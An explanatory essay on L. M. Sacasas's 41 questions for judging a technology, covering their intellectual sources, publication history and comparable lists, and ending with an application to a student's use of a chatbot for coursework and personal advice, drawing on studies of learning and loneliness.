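# L. M. Sacasas's 41 questions for judging a technology

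## Where the 41 questions came from

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American writer on technology and the moral life. In November 2014 he published a list of 41 questions for people to ask themselves about any made thing, from a hammer to a search engine. The questions concern a tool's effects on its user, other people and the rest of the world. The first is "What sort of person will the use of this technology make of me?" Others cover habits, the sense of time and place, the labor and materials behind a device, and who is responsible for the results. Sacasas reposted the list in 2021, and an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that August brought it a much larger audience.

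### The critics behind the list

Sacasas became interested in technology through theology. He told the religious magazine Wayfare that as a graduate student he read the sociologist Craig Gay's *The Way of the Modern World*. The book argues that many Christians profess a faith but live as practical atheists, because economic, political and technological structures shape their habits without their noticing. One chapter led Sacasas to Lewis Mumford, the historian of machines and cities, to the philosophers Hannah Arendt and Martin Heidegger, and to Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist who argued that the search for efficient means had come to govern modern society. Gay's concern with the gap between belief and habit influenced the 41 questions, which suit a person who already has beliefs about how to live and suspects that their daily habits conflict with them.

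Sacasas, who runs the Christian Study Center in Gainesville, Florida, wrote a blog for years called The Frailest Thing, after Pascal's description of human life. In 2018, according to the podcast Lost Prophets, he launched the newsletter The Convivial Society. Its title combines the titles of Ellul's *The Technological Society* and *Tools for Conviviality*, a 1973 book by the historian and social critic Ivan Illich.

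Illich called a tool convivial if people can learn it, master it and use it for their own ends without becoming dependent on it. A handsaw would qualify. He contrasted such tools with industrial ones, which for him included institutions such as schools and hospitals as well as factory machines. As Sacasas explains him, Illich worried first about deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never gain it, because a tool or an institution does the work. They then depend on goods and services that they cannot produce for themselves. As a result, they stop feeling secure and competent in the world, and neighbors who used to look after one another hand that care over to companies and agencies. Illich wanted people to be capable because he thought families and small communities needed capable members, not so that they could live in isolation.

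Sacasas's question 21, on whether a technology automates or outsources "labor or responsibilities that are morally essential," is close to a restatement of Illich.

### The post of November 2014

On November 26, 2014, Om Malik, the founder of the technology news site Gigaom, wrote that "we in tech don't understand the emotional aspect of our work" or its moral aspect, and that it was time to add an emotional and moral dimension to products. Sacasas replied three days later with *Do Artifacts Have Ethics?* (2014), on The Frailest Thing. He welcomed the admission but was a little appalled by it. Malik specifically asked companies to use data ethically and write clear terms of service. Sacasas considered this ordinary decency toward customers, and found it disconcerting that anyone in the industry would present it as a discovery.

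His main objection, though, was to the word "add." Here he borrowed from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" that they do. In a 1977 passage that Sacasas quotes in *One Does Not Simply Add Ethics To Technology*, Winner argued that different ideas of political life call for different technologies. Anyone who wanted to make citizens feel powerless, he wrote, could do no better than to keep the systems already in place. Sacasas replaced "politics" with "ethics" in Winner's question and also answered yes. If artifacts have ethics, a product has a moral dimension before its maker thinks about it, and the only open question is whether people recognize it.

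Sacasas says that when people think about the morality of a tool at all, they tend to think about what someone does with it, such as whether a hammer is used to build a house or break a head. He agrees that this matters but says it isn't the only consideration. A person might also ask how having the hammer in hand changes the way the world looks, or what feelings it arouses. The 41 questions follow immediately as more examples of this kind of question, and he calls them a start.

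### Does the reply to neutrality succeed?

Sacasas argues against the neutrality view, which holds that a tool has no moral character and that only the purpose it is used for matters. *The Ethics of Artifacts*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, treats this as the common-sense position. Sacasas likens it to the slogan that guns don't kill people, which makes the view sound cruder than it is.

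A careful defender of the view that tools are morally neutral would begin by pointing out that a carpenter and a murderer may use the same hammer, so whatever makes the first act right and the second wrong must lie in the people. The defender can admit that tools differ in what they make easy, as a rifle makes killing easier than a cushion does. But ease is a physical fact, and it becomes good or bad only through somebody's choices. The defender can add that only people can answer for what they do, so moral talk about tools may give the guilty an excuse.

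Sacasas disputes only the step from the sameness argument to the conclusion that "What will I do with this tool?" is the only moral question. His example of the hammer is fairly weak, since people seldom carry one around. He gave Wayfare a better example years later. Once people began to carry cameras all the time, he said, every walk and every conversation became something they could photograph. That changes their experience even if they never take a picture and so do nothing, good or bad, with the camera.

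A father who spends his daughter's birthday partly looking for photographs to take gives her less attention, and a list of his purposes and the photographs he took would not show this. If that loss of attention matters morally, as it seems to, the neutrality view has left something out.

The camera example shows that a tool can change what people notice and want, but that doesn't settle whether the camera carries values. A mountain or bad weather can also change what people notice and want, and nobody thinks the weather has values. A defender of neutrality can drop the word "only," widen the moral question to include the effects of merely having a tool around, and still hold that all the value lies in people.

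To get further, Sacasas needs a premise about design, which Winner supplies. Unlike mountains, artifacts are designed, and in Winner's view, as the Oxford summary reports it, they literally embody the designer's moral and political values. This fits the phone camera better than the hammer, because engineers chose to put the lens and the means of publishing on one device. A defender of neutrality can still answer that the values belong to the engineers. That answer technically preserves neutrality, but it makes the designers responsible and so removes much of the view's appeal to the industry. Sacasas observes in *One Does Not Simply Add Ethics To Technology* that the industry likes neutrality because it relieves those who design and sell technology of responsibility for the consequences.

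Sacasas gives two more reasons why the view that technology is neutral is popular. Western societies have placed enormous hopes in technology, which depend on its being harmless or beneficial. And in a society whose members disagree about ethics, neutral technology seems to offer a way around the disagreement. These explanations may well be right, but people's reasons for wanting the view to be true are not evidence that it is false.

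In the same post he makes a much stronger claim, that contemporary technology "embodies a positive ethic" with axioms such as "faster is always better" and "efficiency is always good." He has in mind Ellul and the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who held that modern devices deliver their benefits while hiding the machinery and sparing people the effort. Because the claim is about modern products in general, the hammer and the camera can't establish it, and Sacasas mostly states the axioms rather than arguing for them. Evidence would have to come from what firms choose to build and what customers buy.

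The philosopher Philip Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, suggests more modestly that an artifact can be a factor in a moral outcome without being an agent in it. Sacasas's list depends only on this weaker claim. Nearly all of his questions concern what "the use of this technology" does, and a person can answer them honestly while believing that a hammer is just an inert object.

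### From the blog to The Ezra Klein Show

The list first appeared in 2014, although Sacasas's 2021 repost in The Convivial Society, *The Questions Concerning Technology*, dates it to 2016. The repost also says that more than six years have passed since then, which is inconsistent with 2016. A course copy of the original post on a North Carolina State University site ends with the date November 29, 2014. The same date appears in the web address of a bookmark saved on December 3 in the feed of Data & Society, a research institute. On December 5, in *Friday Links* (2014), Sacasas told readers that the post was becoming one of the most viewed on his site.

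The questions are the same in both versions. The only addition is a joke after question 14, which asks whether using the technology brings joy. Sacasas notes that he wrote that question before he had heard of Marie Kondo, the tidying expert.

In 2014 Sacasas was answering a man who wanted to add ethics to products. By 2021 he had been reading stories about people astonished that anyone could use a given technology destructively. Someone suggested to him that decent people find it hard to think like bad ones, an idea that came from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Sacasas thought that trying to think like bad people might be useful but was too narrow, since a technology can matter morally even when no one means harm. He also had reservations about "tech ethics", which had become a movement by then, and about critics who held that only political economy counts, that is, the ownership, profit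 and power that decide which technologies get built and who gains from them. Against these critics, he argued that people also need to think about the moral side of technology.

Many readers now encountered the 2014 text as if it were new. In *41 Questions We Should Ask Ourselves About the Technology We Use*, the blogger Jason Kottke credited the questions to an issue of the newsletter. The description of Klein's episode, New York Times Opinion's *41 Questions For The Technologies We Use, and That Use Us*, describes the list as "recently" published, although it links to the original post. Ezra's Bookshelf, a site that catalogs the books Klein's guests recommend, dates the episode to August 3, 2021.

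Klein, already a keen reader of Sacasas, got in touch with him because of the list, according to Lost Prophets. According to the episode description, most criticism of technology weighs whether a given technology is good or bad, while an older tradition looks at how technologies change the people who use them and at what those people want in the first place. Klein liked the questions because they made him think about himself as well as his devices. Sacasas recommended three books to Klein's listeners: Illich's *Tools for Conviviality*, Arendt's *The Human Condition* and Borgmann's *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*.

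In the repost, Sacasas said he had once thought of expanding each question by explaining its logic and giving a concrete case, and he wondered about doing so as an occasional series. He also used the 2014 post's title for a collection of his essays, where the post comes right after the preface.

### Older sets of questions

Within a week of the original post, readers had reminded Sacasas that he was not the first to draw up such a list. One pointed him to six questions by the media critic Neil Postman and to 76 "reasonable questions" wrongly attributed to Jacques Ellul. Another reader, Doug Hill, asked the head of the International Jacques Ellul Society, who said that the 76 questions were definitely not Ellul's. Hill then wrote to Stephanie Mills, the editor of a 1997 book called *Turning Away from Technology*, and reported her account in the comments to *Friday Links*. According to Mills,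 the core of the list came from a 1978 paper by Hazel Henderson. Participants in two conferences sponsored by the Foundation for Deep Ecology in the early 1990s added to it, and Mills combined and refined the results.

The misattribution to Ellul has persisted. The P2P Foundation says the questions come from a list that Ellul wrote, and the magazine Geez prints them under his name with a note that their origin is unconfirmed. A writer at The New Atlantis doubted the attribution but wrongly guessed that members of the Ellul society had written them.

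Mills's *78 Reasonable Questions to Ask About Any Technology* has nine headings, from "Ecological" to "Aesthetic," and many of its questions have a counterpart in Sacasas. Both lists include a question about what a technology allows people to ignore, for example. But Mills also asks whether an ordinary person can repair the technology and where it must go when it breaks, whereas Sacasas's question about the earth covers only what the tool required of it before it could be used. She asks about warfare, craft, noise and ugliness, and whether a technology concentrates power or equalizes it and strengthens transnational corporations. Sacasas comes close to this when he asks at whose expense a technology empowers him and whether the systems behind it are just. But none of his 41 questions is about who owns the technology or profits from it, which is a considerable gap for anyone who takes political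 economy seriously.

Mills's questions are nearly always about the technology ("it"), while Sacasas's are usually about the person using it ("me"). Sacasas also leaves the verdict to the person answering, whereas Mills's contributors had already reached theirs and offered the questions as tools for "dismantling the megamachine."

The media theorist Marshall McLuhan and his son Eric used only four questions, which Sacasas sets out in another post, *Evaluating the Promise of Technological Outsourcing*. They asked what a new thing enhances, what it makes obsolete, what older thing it brings back, and what it turns into when pushed to its limit. The McLuhans meant these questions to apply to anything people make, including a zipper or a proposition in Euclid. Sacasas covers the first two well by asking which practices a technology cultivates and displaces, and which possibilities it opens and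 closes. He doesn't ask what older things it brings back, and none of his questions is quite like the McLuhans' fourth.

The omission of reversal is odd, because Sacasas describes it very well elsewhere. On The Frailest Thing he discusses the novelist Karen Russell, who became addicted, in her word, to watching her baby through a monitor that streamed to her phone. Parents monitor to relieve anxiety, Sacasas writes, and the monitoring makes them more anxious, so they monitor more. Question 15 would bring out the anxiety, but the McLuhans' question would also show that the monitor, used heavily enough, defeats the parent's purpose in buying it. Question 37 asks what the world would be like if everyone used the technology "exactly as I use it," which covers use by more people but not heavier use by each person.

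Of the McLuhans' questions, Sacasas developed the one about obsolescence most. Following Borgmann, he pointed out that new tools displace human effort as well as older tools, and he sorted that effort into work of the body, mind, heart, conscience and will. He then asked what the effort was for, whether it was essential or incidental to that end, and which skills it had maintained. A person who pays someone else to perform acts of charity gets the charitable result but loses part of what would have made the acts virtuous. A driver who follows GPS directions arrives but may get to know the place less well. Sacasas wanted a way to tell which displacements people would regret, though he did not think they could or should avoid them all. These follow-up questions are more useful for that than question 21, the single line he had given the subject.

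## How to work through the list

Sacasas numbered his questions but didn't group them, and they move quickly from one subject to another. The table shortens them and sorts them by what a person needs to answer them. The questions on the left concern the user's own life and relationships, so the user can begin by observing themselves. The questions on the right concern other people, the earth and responsibility, and they require outside facts and moral judgment.

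| Start by observing yourself | Find outside facts and make a moral judgment |
|---|---|
| 1. The sort of person you become | 11. What it required of other people |
| 2. Habits you form | 12. What it required of other creatures |
| 3. Your experience of time | 13. What it required of the earth |
| 4. Your experience of place | 16. How it empowers you, and at whose expense |
| 5. How you relate to other people | 20. Better uses for the same resources |
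| 6. How you relate to the world around you | 24. Actions it makes possible, and whether that is good |
| 7. Practices it cultivates | 25. Actions it rules out, and whether that is good |
| 8. Practices it displaces | 28. Limits your use puts on others |
| 9. What you notice | 29. What it requires of people who deal with you |
| 10. What you ignore | 33. Possible harms to you, others or the world |
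| 14. Whether it brings you joy | 34. Systems it depends on, and whether they are just |
| 15. Whether it makes you anxious | 35. Whether you come to see people as means |
| 17. Your feelings toward others | 37. The world if everyone used it as you do |
| 18. Whether you can imagine life without it | 38. Risks to others, and whether they consented |
| 19. How you divide your time | 39. Whether you can undo the results, or live with them |
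| 21. Whether it takes over morally essential work | 40. Whether it makes a neighbor easier to neglect |
| 22. Desires it creates | 41. Whether you can be held responsible, and would rather not be |
| 23. Desires it weakens | |
| 26. Your idea of a good life | |
| 27. Limits it puts on you | |
| 30. Assumptions about the world | |
| 31. What you learn about yourself | |
| 32. What you learn about others, and whether you should know it | |
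| 36. Whether you think more or less | |

A few questions could go in either column. For question 21, a person can see from their own behavior that a device has taken over some duty, but they also have to decide which duties are morally essential. Question 35 is about the user's attitude, though other people bear the consequences.

Sacasas divides the subject differently. He told Wayfare that the list repeats the same questions for the self, the community, and nature or the world. The pattern is clearest in questions 11 to 13, which cover people, creatures and the earth in turn. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots for wellbeing, is arranged similarly, in circles that widen from the person to social groups and then to society and culture. It also warns that a question in the innermost circle doesn't concern the person alone. The same is true of Sacasas's headings. Even joy (question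 14) can involve other people, since a motorcycle that a man enjoys riding may keep his neighbors awake.

Hardly anyone will answer 41 questions before buying a household appliance. When Wayfare's editor, Zachary Davis, raised this difficulty, Sacasas replied that people don't have to learn the questions and that he could have written 141 of them. He only wanted to make people thoughtful about their tools. That is a good answer for someone who reads the list once and comes away more alert, but it is less help to someone making a decision, who still has to choose where to start and may well start with the comfortable questions.

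*Three questions on AI for you, from Pope Leo* offers a much shorter list, which Schneider wrote for people at his church, drawing on the pope's encyclical on AI. The first of its three questions is "Is it keeping you from a relationship you could be having?" A person can remember that question while using a tool, but not all 41 of Sacasas's. However, it wouldn't prompt them to ask where the metals in a phone came from.

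### The moral ideas behind the questions

Question 1 belongs to virtue ethics, which judges conduct largely by the character it expresses and builds. Insulting strangers online for one evening may do little harm, but a person who does it every night becomes more contemptuous. The question is hard to answer as written because "what sort of person" could mean anything. A teacher writing in Edutopia's *What's Your Take* (2026) asks students nearly the same question about AI, but gives them traits to look for, such as curious and capable or dependent and passive.

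Questions 9 and 10 are about attention, which matters morally because people can't respond to what they don't notice. For example, a member of the Humane Tech Community, an online forum, wrote in the thread *Michael Sacasas* that on video calls with family, seeing their own face on the screen was mostly a distraction from listening to the other person.

Question 37, on what would happen if everyone used the technology the same way, resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle, but Sacasas's version is more about results. One driver who follows a navigation app down a quiet street saves four minutes, but if every driver did it, the street would jam and nobody would save time. Taken literally, Sacasas's word "exactly" makes the question count against harmless uses too. If everyone used a library exactly as one reader does, they would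 all want the same book on the same afternoon, but that isn't a reason not to borrow it. The question works better if "everyone" means everyone with a similar reason.

Question 35 also recalls Kant, who objected to treating people *merely* as means. Sacasas leaves out "merely," which makes the question too broad, since anyone who buys bread uses the baker as a means of getting it. Restoring the word limits the question to cases like a delivery app that shows the courier as a moving dot, so that the customer forgets the courier is a person who may be tired.

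Consent (38) is similarly difficult to apply literally. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Lack of consent therefore can't be enough to condemn a use, since that would condemn all driving. But it does give the user a reason to reduce the risk and to find out whether the people who bear it get anything in return.

Question 40 is whether a technology makes it easier to live as if one had no responsibilities toward a neighbor. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, those responsibilities extend to an injured stranger on the road. The answer can be yes even if the user has wronged no one. For example, a man who has everything delivered no longer meets the old woman next door at the shop and may not find out that she is ill.

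### No weights and no verdict

Answers to the questions can conflict. A daughter who puts a camera in her elderly father's kitchen so she will know if he falls takes her duty to him seriously, but she may be watching him without his consent. Sacasas doesn't weight the questions or say how many bad answers should rule out a tool.

The P2P Foundation reprints all 41 questions on a wiki page titled *Criteria for Determining the Ethics of Artefacts*, but the title is inaccurate. A criterion needs a standard, and a question about how a technology will affect someone's experience of time doesn't provide one. By contrast, Axbom (2025) rewrote and extended the rules that the writer Wendell Berry set out in 1987 for adopting a new tool. Under Axbom's version, new technology should be clearly better than what it replaces, most people should be able to repair it or get it repaired nearby, and it shouldn't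 disrupt anything good that already exists. A tool can fail these tests, although Axbom admits that many of them have no strict yes-or-no answer. Anyone who uses the tests also accepts Axbom's values from the start.

Sacasas leaves the choice of values to the user. He told Wayfare that people have a basis for judging technology only once they ask what people are for, a question he takes from Berry. The answer affects whether something counts for or against a tool. Question 16 begins with how a technology empowers the user, and most people would count more power as a gain. Sacasas believes on theological grounds that the body's limits are good, so he might count some of that power as a loss. Two families could agree on every fact about the kitchen camera and still disagree about keeping it, because one cares most about the old man's safety and the other about his independence.

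In *DNA Kits, Alchemy, and the Essence of Technology* (The Frailest Thing), Sacasas discusses a company that offered to match roommates by saliva sample and personality test. The case led him to a question that isn't among the 41: what assumptions about human nature does my use of a technology depend on? It would be sensible to ask this first, since it makes the user's own view of people explicit.

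Elsewhere on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas is more pessimistic. He expects all efforts to apply ethics to technology to fail because the public has no robust consensus about human flourishing or ethical norms. He thinks meaningful discussion of the subject may be possible only in communities with a shared vision of the good life, and modern technologies operate on a much larger scale than those communities.

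This seems too strong. Countries removed lead from gasoline without settling what people are for, because people who disagree about the good life mostly agree that poisoning children is bad. Disagreement is a much bigger obstacle for questions 1 and 26, on character and the good life, than for questions 33 and 38, on harm and consent.

Still, he has a point about small groups. *Discerning AI Together*, a guide for church leaders from Cultivating Communities, recommends that congregations decide together how to use a technology, citing the Amish as an example. It also recommends a University of Notre Dame framework built on dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. A congregation that accepts all five already has much of the prior view that Sacasas says it needs.

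### From questions to a decision

The six steps below combine advice Sacasas has given in various places with some additions, because he never set out a procedure himself. They use the kitchen camera as the example.

1. Specify the use. This comes from Sacasas, who thinks it senseless to be for or against technology in general and tells people to look at particular technologies. "Cameras" is too broad, while "a daughter checks her father's kitchen on her phone in case he has fallen" is about right. The choice here is how much of the surrounding system to include. Sacasas's example is the railroad, which needed tracks and then time zones, and so changed how people far from any train experienced time. The daughter should at least include the company that stores the video.

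2. Name the alternative. Sacasas goes part of the way in The Frailest Thing by asking what labor a tool displaces. The addition is to pick one realistic alternative and put the same questions to it. Compared with a daily phone call, the camera takes away a conversation. Compared with a nursing home, it lets the father stay in his own kitchen. The daughter has to decide which of these she would really do without the camera.

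3. Choose the questions that bite. Sacasas allows this, and it is what Ezra Klein did in their interview. According to New York Times Opinion, Klein asked him to talk through some of the questions, and Klein put 11 to 13 to him as a group. An additional safeguard is to take at least one question each on self, community and world, plus one that the user would rather skip. For the daughter, that may be question 40, because the camera could make it easier not to visit.

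4. Gather answers. For the left-hand column, Sacasas's method is to pay attention to how a tool is working on him and what compulsions it creates. He has also noticed that knowing about a technology's bad effects tempts him to think he is immune to them. The right-hand column needs other sources, and this part is an addition. The daughter can ask her father what he thinks of the camera, and she can find out who else is able to see the video. In the excerpt that Jason Kottke quotes in *41 Questions We Should Ask Ourselves About the Technology We Use*, Sacasas says that digital life may begin in a mine with inhumane working conditions, very far from the tablet on his couch. Nobody learns that by introspection.

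5. Decide whether to keep, limit, replace or refuse the tool. The four options are an addition, but Sacasas has used most of them. When he started his newsletter, he gave up his blog's Facebook page, cut back on Twitter, and described the newsletter as a "simple, non-coercive tool" for reaching readers. He also advises people to begin with the good they want to pursue and to limit tools that get in its way. If the daughter wants her father to live safely at home without feeling watched, she might replace the camera with an alarm he wears and a call every evening.

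6. Set a date to look again. This is also an addition. Many of the questions are about what a technology *will* do, so the first answers are partly guesses, and habits take time to show. Question 39 helps with the date. If the effects would be hard to undo, the user should check early, or try the tool for a week before committing to it.

The steps don't determine how much weight each answer gets. A reasonable rule for the fifth step is that the user's convenience can't outweigh a serious risk to somebody who hasn't agreed to it. People who reject that rule should at least state another before they look at the answers.

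### Does the wording lean against technology?

A reader who suspects that Sacasas's list is too negative about technology can try the wording of its questions on things that nearly everyone is glad to have. Tables, alarm clocks and ovens would work, since the hosts of Lost Prophets point out that the questions apply to them as well as to AI. A writer in the Columbia Journalism Review made a similar complaint about technology criticism, though not about Sacasas, saying that it "skews negative and nihilistic."

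Question 24 is well framed because it allows a favorable answer. It asks what actions a technology makes possible and whether this is good, and the owner of an oven can say yes. Question 25, on the actions a technology rules out, is just as open, since a lock on a medicine cabinet is useful for what it prevents.

Question 14 is favorable to technology, but joy is an odd standard. Few people get joy from an alarm clock, and probably nobody does from a smoke detector, yet it would be foolish to throw them out. Question 16 is loaded, because "At whose expense?" assumes that somebody loses. Reading glasses empower the wearer at hardly anyone's expense. "Is it at anyone's expense?" would be fairer.

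The choice of questions is more slanted than their wording. Question 33 covers potential harms to the user, others and the world, but no question covers potential benefits to them. The user can still think of benefits while answering other questions, but has to do so unprompted. A diabetic who considers question 18 may be quite unable to imagine living without an insulin pump, and a parent who asks question 37 about the measles vaccine will picture a world with very little measles.

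Sacasas intends some of this slant. He told Wayfare that he wanted the questions to disrupt, among other things, the assumption that technology has largely been a force for good in history. He has also conceded on The Frailest Thing that people may justly accuse him of "a measure of pessimism." The slant is a reasonable corrective for someone considering a new gadget, since the advertising has already covered the benefits. It would be a poor guide for a hospital choosing a scanner, where overlooking a benefit could lead to deaths. The easiest fix is to add a question about benefits next to question 33 and to ask what harm would come from refusing the tool.

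### What readers have done with it

Most readers who have written about the list have passed it on without recording their answers. Sacasas says in The Convivial Society that a few developers and programmers found the questions useful enough to print out and post in their workspaces. He doesn't say whether any of them changed a product as a result.

The original post from The Frailest Thing was a reading in fall 2024 for an honors section of STS 302, "Contemporary Science, Technology and Human Values," at North Carolina State University. The course copy contains only the post, with no exercise attached.

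*Questions concerning technology*, on the Christian teachers' site Transforming Teachers, recommends the list to creators and consumers of technology but quotes only the first five questions, all from the left-hand column. A teacher who read only those five would miss the questions about miners, consent and justice. Kottke's sample of five is better balanced, with two questions from the left (3 and 22) and three from the right (12, 16 and 35).

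A member of the Humane Tech Community forum reposted all 41 questions and asked why the industry wasn't addressing even some of them. Another member replied that the drive for short-term growth limits the questions any company can ask itself, and saw the list as a "personal evaluation toolkit" for deciding whether to use something. The list probably does work best for personal decisions, because a shopper who dislikes the answers can choose not to buy the product, while a programmer may have no authority to drop a feature.

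None of these readers reports measuring an effect, and there seems to be no published test of whether the list changes what people do. A teacher could test this fairly easily by giving half a class the 41 questions and the other half a plain request to think about their phones, then comparing the two groups' phone use a couple of months later. The plain request matters because Sacasas's stated aim is thoughtfulness, and that one sentence might prompt as much of it as the full list.

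## What a chatbot does to its user

A hypothetical second-year university student uses a general chatbot, a program that converses using a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text). In the afternoons she has it draft her coursework. At night she tells it about a quarrel with her roommate and asks what to do. These count as two uses because one of Sacasas's questions may have a bad answer for the coursework but not for the advice about her roommate.

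Between 2024 and 2026, Sacasas wrote at least four essays in The Convivial Society that are relevant to the student's case. He doesn't apply the 41 questions to a chatbot in any of them, so the answers for her combine his arguments with evidence he doesn't discuss.

### Thinking and skill

Questions 7, 8, 21 and 36 concern the practices a tool cultivates and displaces, whether it takes over morally essential work, and whether its user thinks more or less. In *Re-sourcing the Mind* (2024), Sacasas argues that searching for words changes what people think and feel, and that they don't start with a finished thought. He calls this search the labor of articulation, and believes people discover who they are partly by trying to explain themselves to somebody else. People who have a language model write for them also hand over some of this work, which he suggests may amount to "the outsourcing of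 a fundamentally human activity."

The rest of his argument is about memory. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns the inventor of writing that people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories. Language models depend on writing, since developers train them on huge amounts of text. Sacasas adds that people who keep little in their heads have little to draw on when they need to say something. They feel inadequate, so they are readier to let a machine say it for them.

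The claim about articulation is the stronger of the two, because most people have tried to write down an opinion and found that they didn't quite hold it. The claim about memory is a guess about the student's motives. She may know plenty about the French Revolution and use the chatbot because she has two essays due on Friday.

Sacasas grants that "thoughtless school exercises" make it reasonable to hand the writing to a machine. He worries more about personal writing, such as the toast that one father wrote with ChatGPT for his daughter's wedding. By that standard, the answer to question 21 for coursework depends on the assignment and on how the student uses the chatbot. She loses nothing if it fills in a form confirming that she has read the laboratory rules. If it writes her essay on whether a war was just, she misses the purpose of the assignment, which is to work out her own view. But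 if she sets out her view in three paragraphs and asks the chatbot for objections, she has done the labor of articulation herself.

In *Owning Our Words* (2026), Sacasas quotes the theologian Rowan Williams, who holds that a listener has to assume that a speaker owns their words. Sacasas asks how anyone could own words that a machine produced for them. A politician who delivers a speechwriter's text is a partial counterexample, since voters hold the politician to it, but the politician has to understand the speech and be willing to defend it. The student could apply the same test to her essay by explaining each paragraph to a classmate without looking at it.

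Experiments can test whether she learns less. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone got instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

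Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That makes sense, because the typical programmer without AI had run into and fixed three errors, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one.

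Within the AI group, the four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows what the scores would have been a month later. Still, a student who pastes in an essay question and submits the result is working much like the four who delegated everything.

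The trials of AI tutors are harder to reconcile. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked student to about the 60th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. In October, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in a comparison between sections of the same course. On the same assumption, that would move a middle-ranked student to about the 36th percentile.

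Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the effect of access to the tool, which presumably gave each student more say in how to use it. But the trials also differed in country, subject, the students' ages and the measure of success, so comparing them can't show that the teachers caused the difference in results.

Other trials do show that AI can teach well when somebody has set it up to teach:

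- In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.
- The LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, had human tutors check every message that an AI tutor drafted for students in five British secondary schools. The students later solved 66.2% of new problems, against 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone.
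- *StudentBench* (2026) compared one-hour sessions on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The 2,383 participants gained about as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

The tool in the study by Liu and colleagues was also a tutor, so calling a chatbot a tutor guarantees nothing. On question 36, the student probably thinks less when the chatbot drafts her essays and could think more if it asked her questions about her own drafts. Some chatbots have a study mode intended for this. On question 8, having a chatbot draft essays displaces the practice of making and correcting mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that much of the learning comes from this practice.

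### Relationships

Questions 5 and 17 concern how the student relates to other people and what she feels toward them. Questions 22 and 23 concern the desires that the chatbot creates and weakens. Sacasas's argument in *Embracing Sub-Optimal Relationships* (2024) resembles Illich's account of deskilling. Sacasas writes that people are starved of personal relationships because the pace and scale of modern economic life leave them too little time and attention for one another. They lose the habits that friendship requires, and companies then sell them substitutes for what they have lost. He calls the resulting demand "manufactured neediness."

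Sacasas's example is Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer all day and sends text messages. He finds it almost a parody but takes its appeal seriously, because it offers companionship without responsibility. He thinks this appeals to people because they are exhausted, not because they are selfish.

The student's chatbot has the same appeal. It answers at one in the morning, and she doesn't have to listen to it in return. If she gets used to that, she may come to want listeners who need nothing from her (22), care less about making up with her roommate (23), and find the roommate touchy by comparison (17).

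A chatbot can also help its user. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 1,000 people who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. According to the university, 59% said that it gave them needed support and 53% went to it for advice about dealing with other people. If the student rehearses an apology with the chatbot and then delivers it to the friend, the chatbot has helped the friendship. But 59% of those surveyed said that they would rather talk with friends or family than with AI.

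Surveys can't establish whether the second choice makes people lonelier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. For instance, moving to a strange city might leave a student lonely and also with more free evenings to spend with a chatbot.

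In a four-week experiment from 2025, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice, for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effect of any of these assignments on loneliness or on contact with other people. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. A survey would have found only the second result, and many readers would have taken it as proof of harm. Because everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, it can't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

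Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, come closer to filling that gap. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning each person to stop for one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the sites. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change significantly. They were still slightly less lonely two weeks after the break ended.

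Only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, so the result is better evidence about the student's use of a chatbot in the afternoon than at night. Some participants said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A student who has a chatbot explain the reading has one less reason to ask a classmate, and she could easily miss this if she thought of coursework as a private matter.

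The effect is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations means that a random person from the group without AI would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial leaves out people who would have refused.

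On question 5, the student's coursework habit may leave her with a little less company. None of these studies settles how her late-night talks affect her, or tests Sacasas's larger claim that the economy produces the loneliness it sells remedies for. Her best evidence about the talks is what she does afterward. The chatbot is probably helping if she usually speaks to her roommate the next day, but it may be taking the roommate's place if she has stopped trying.

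### Attention and dependence

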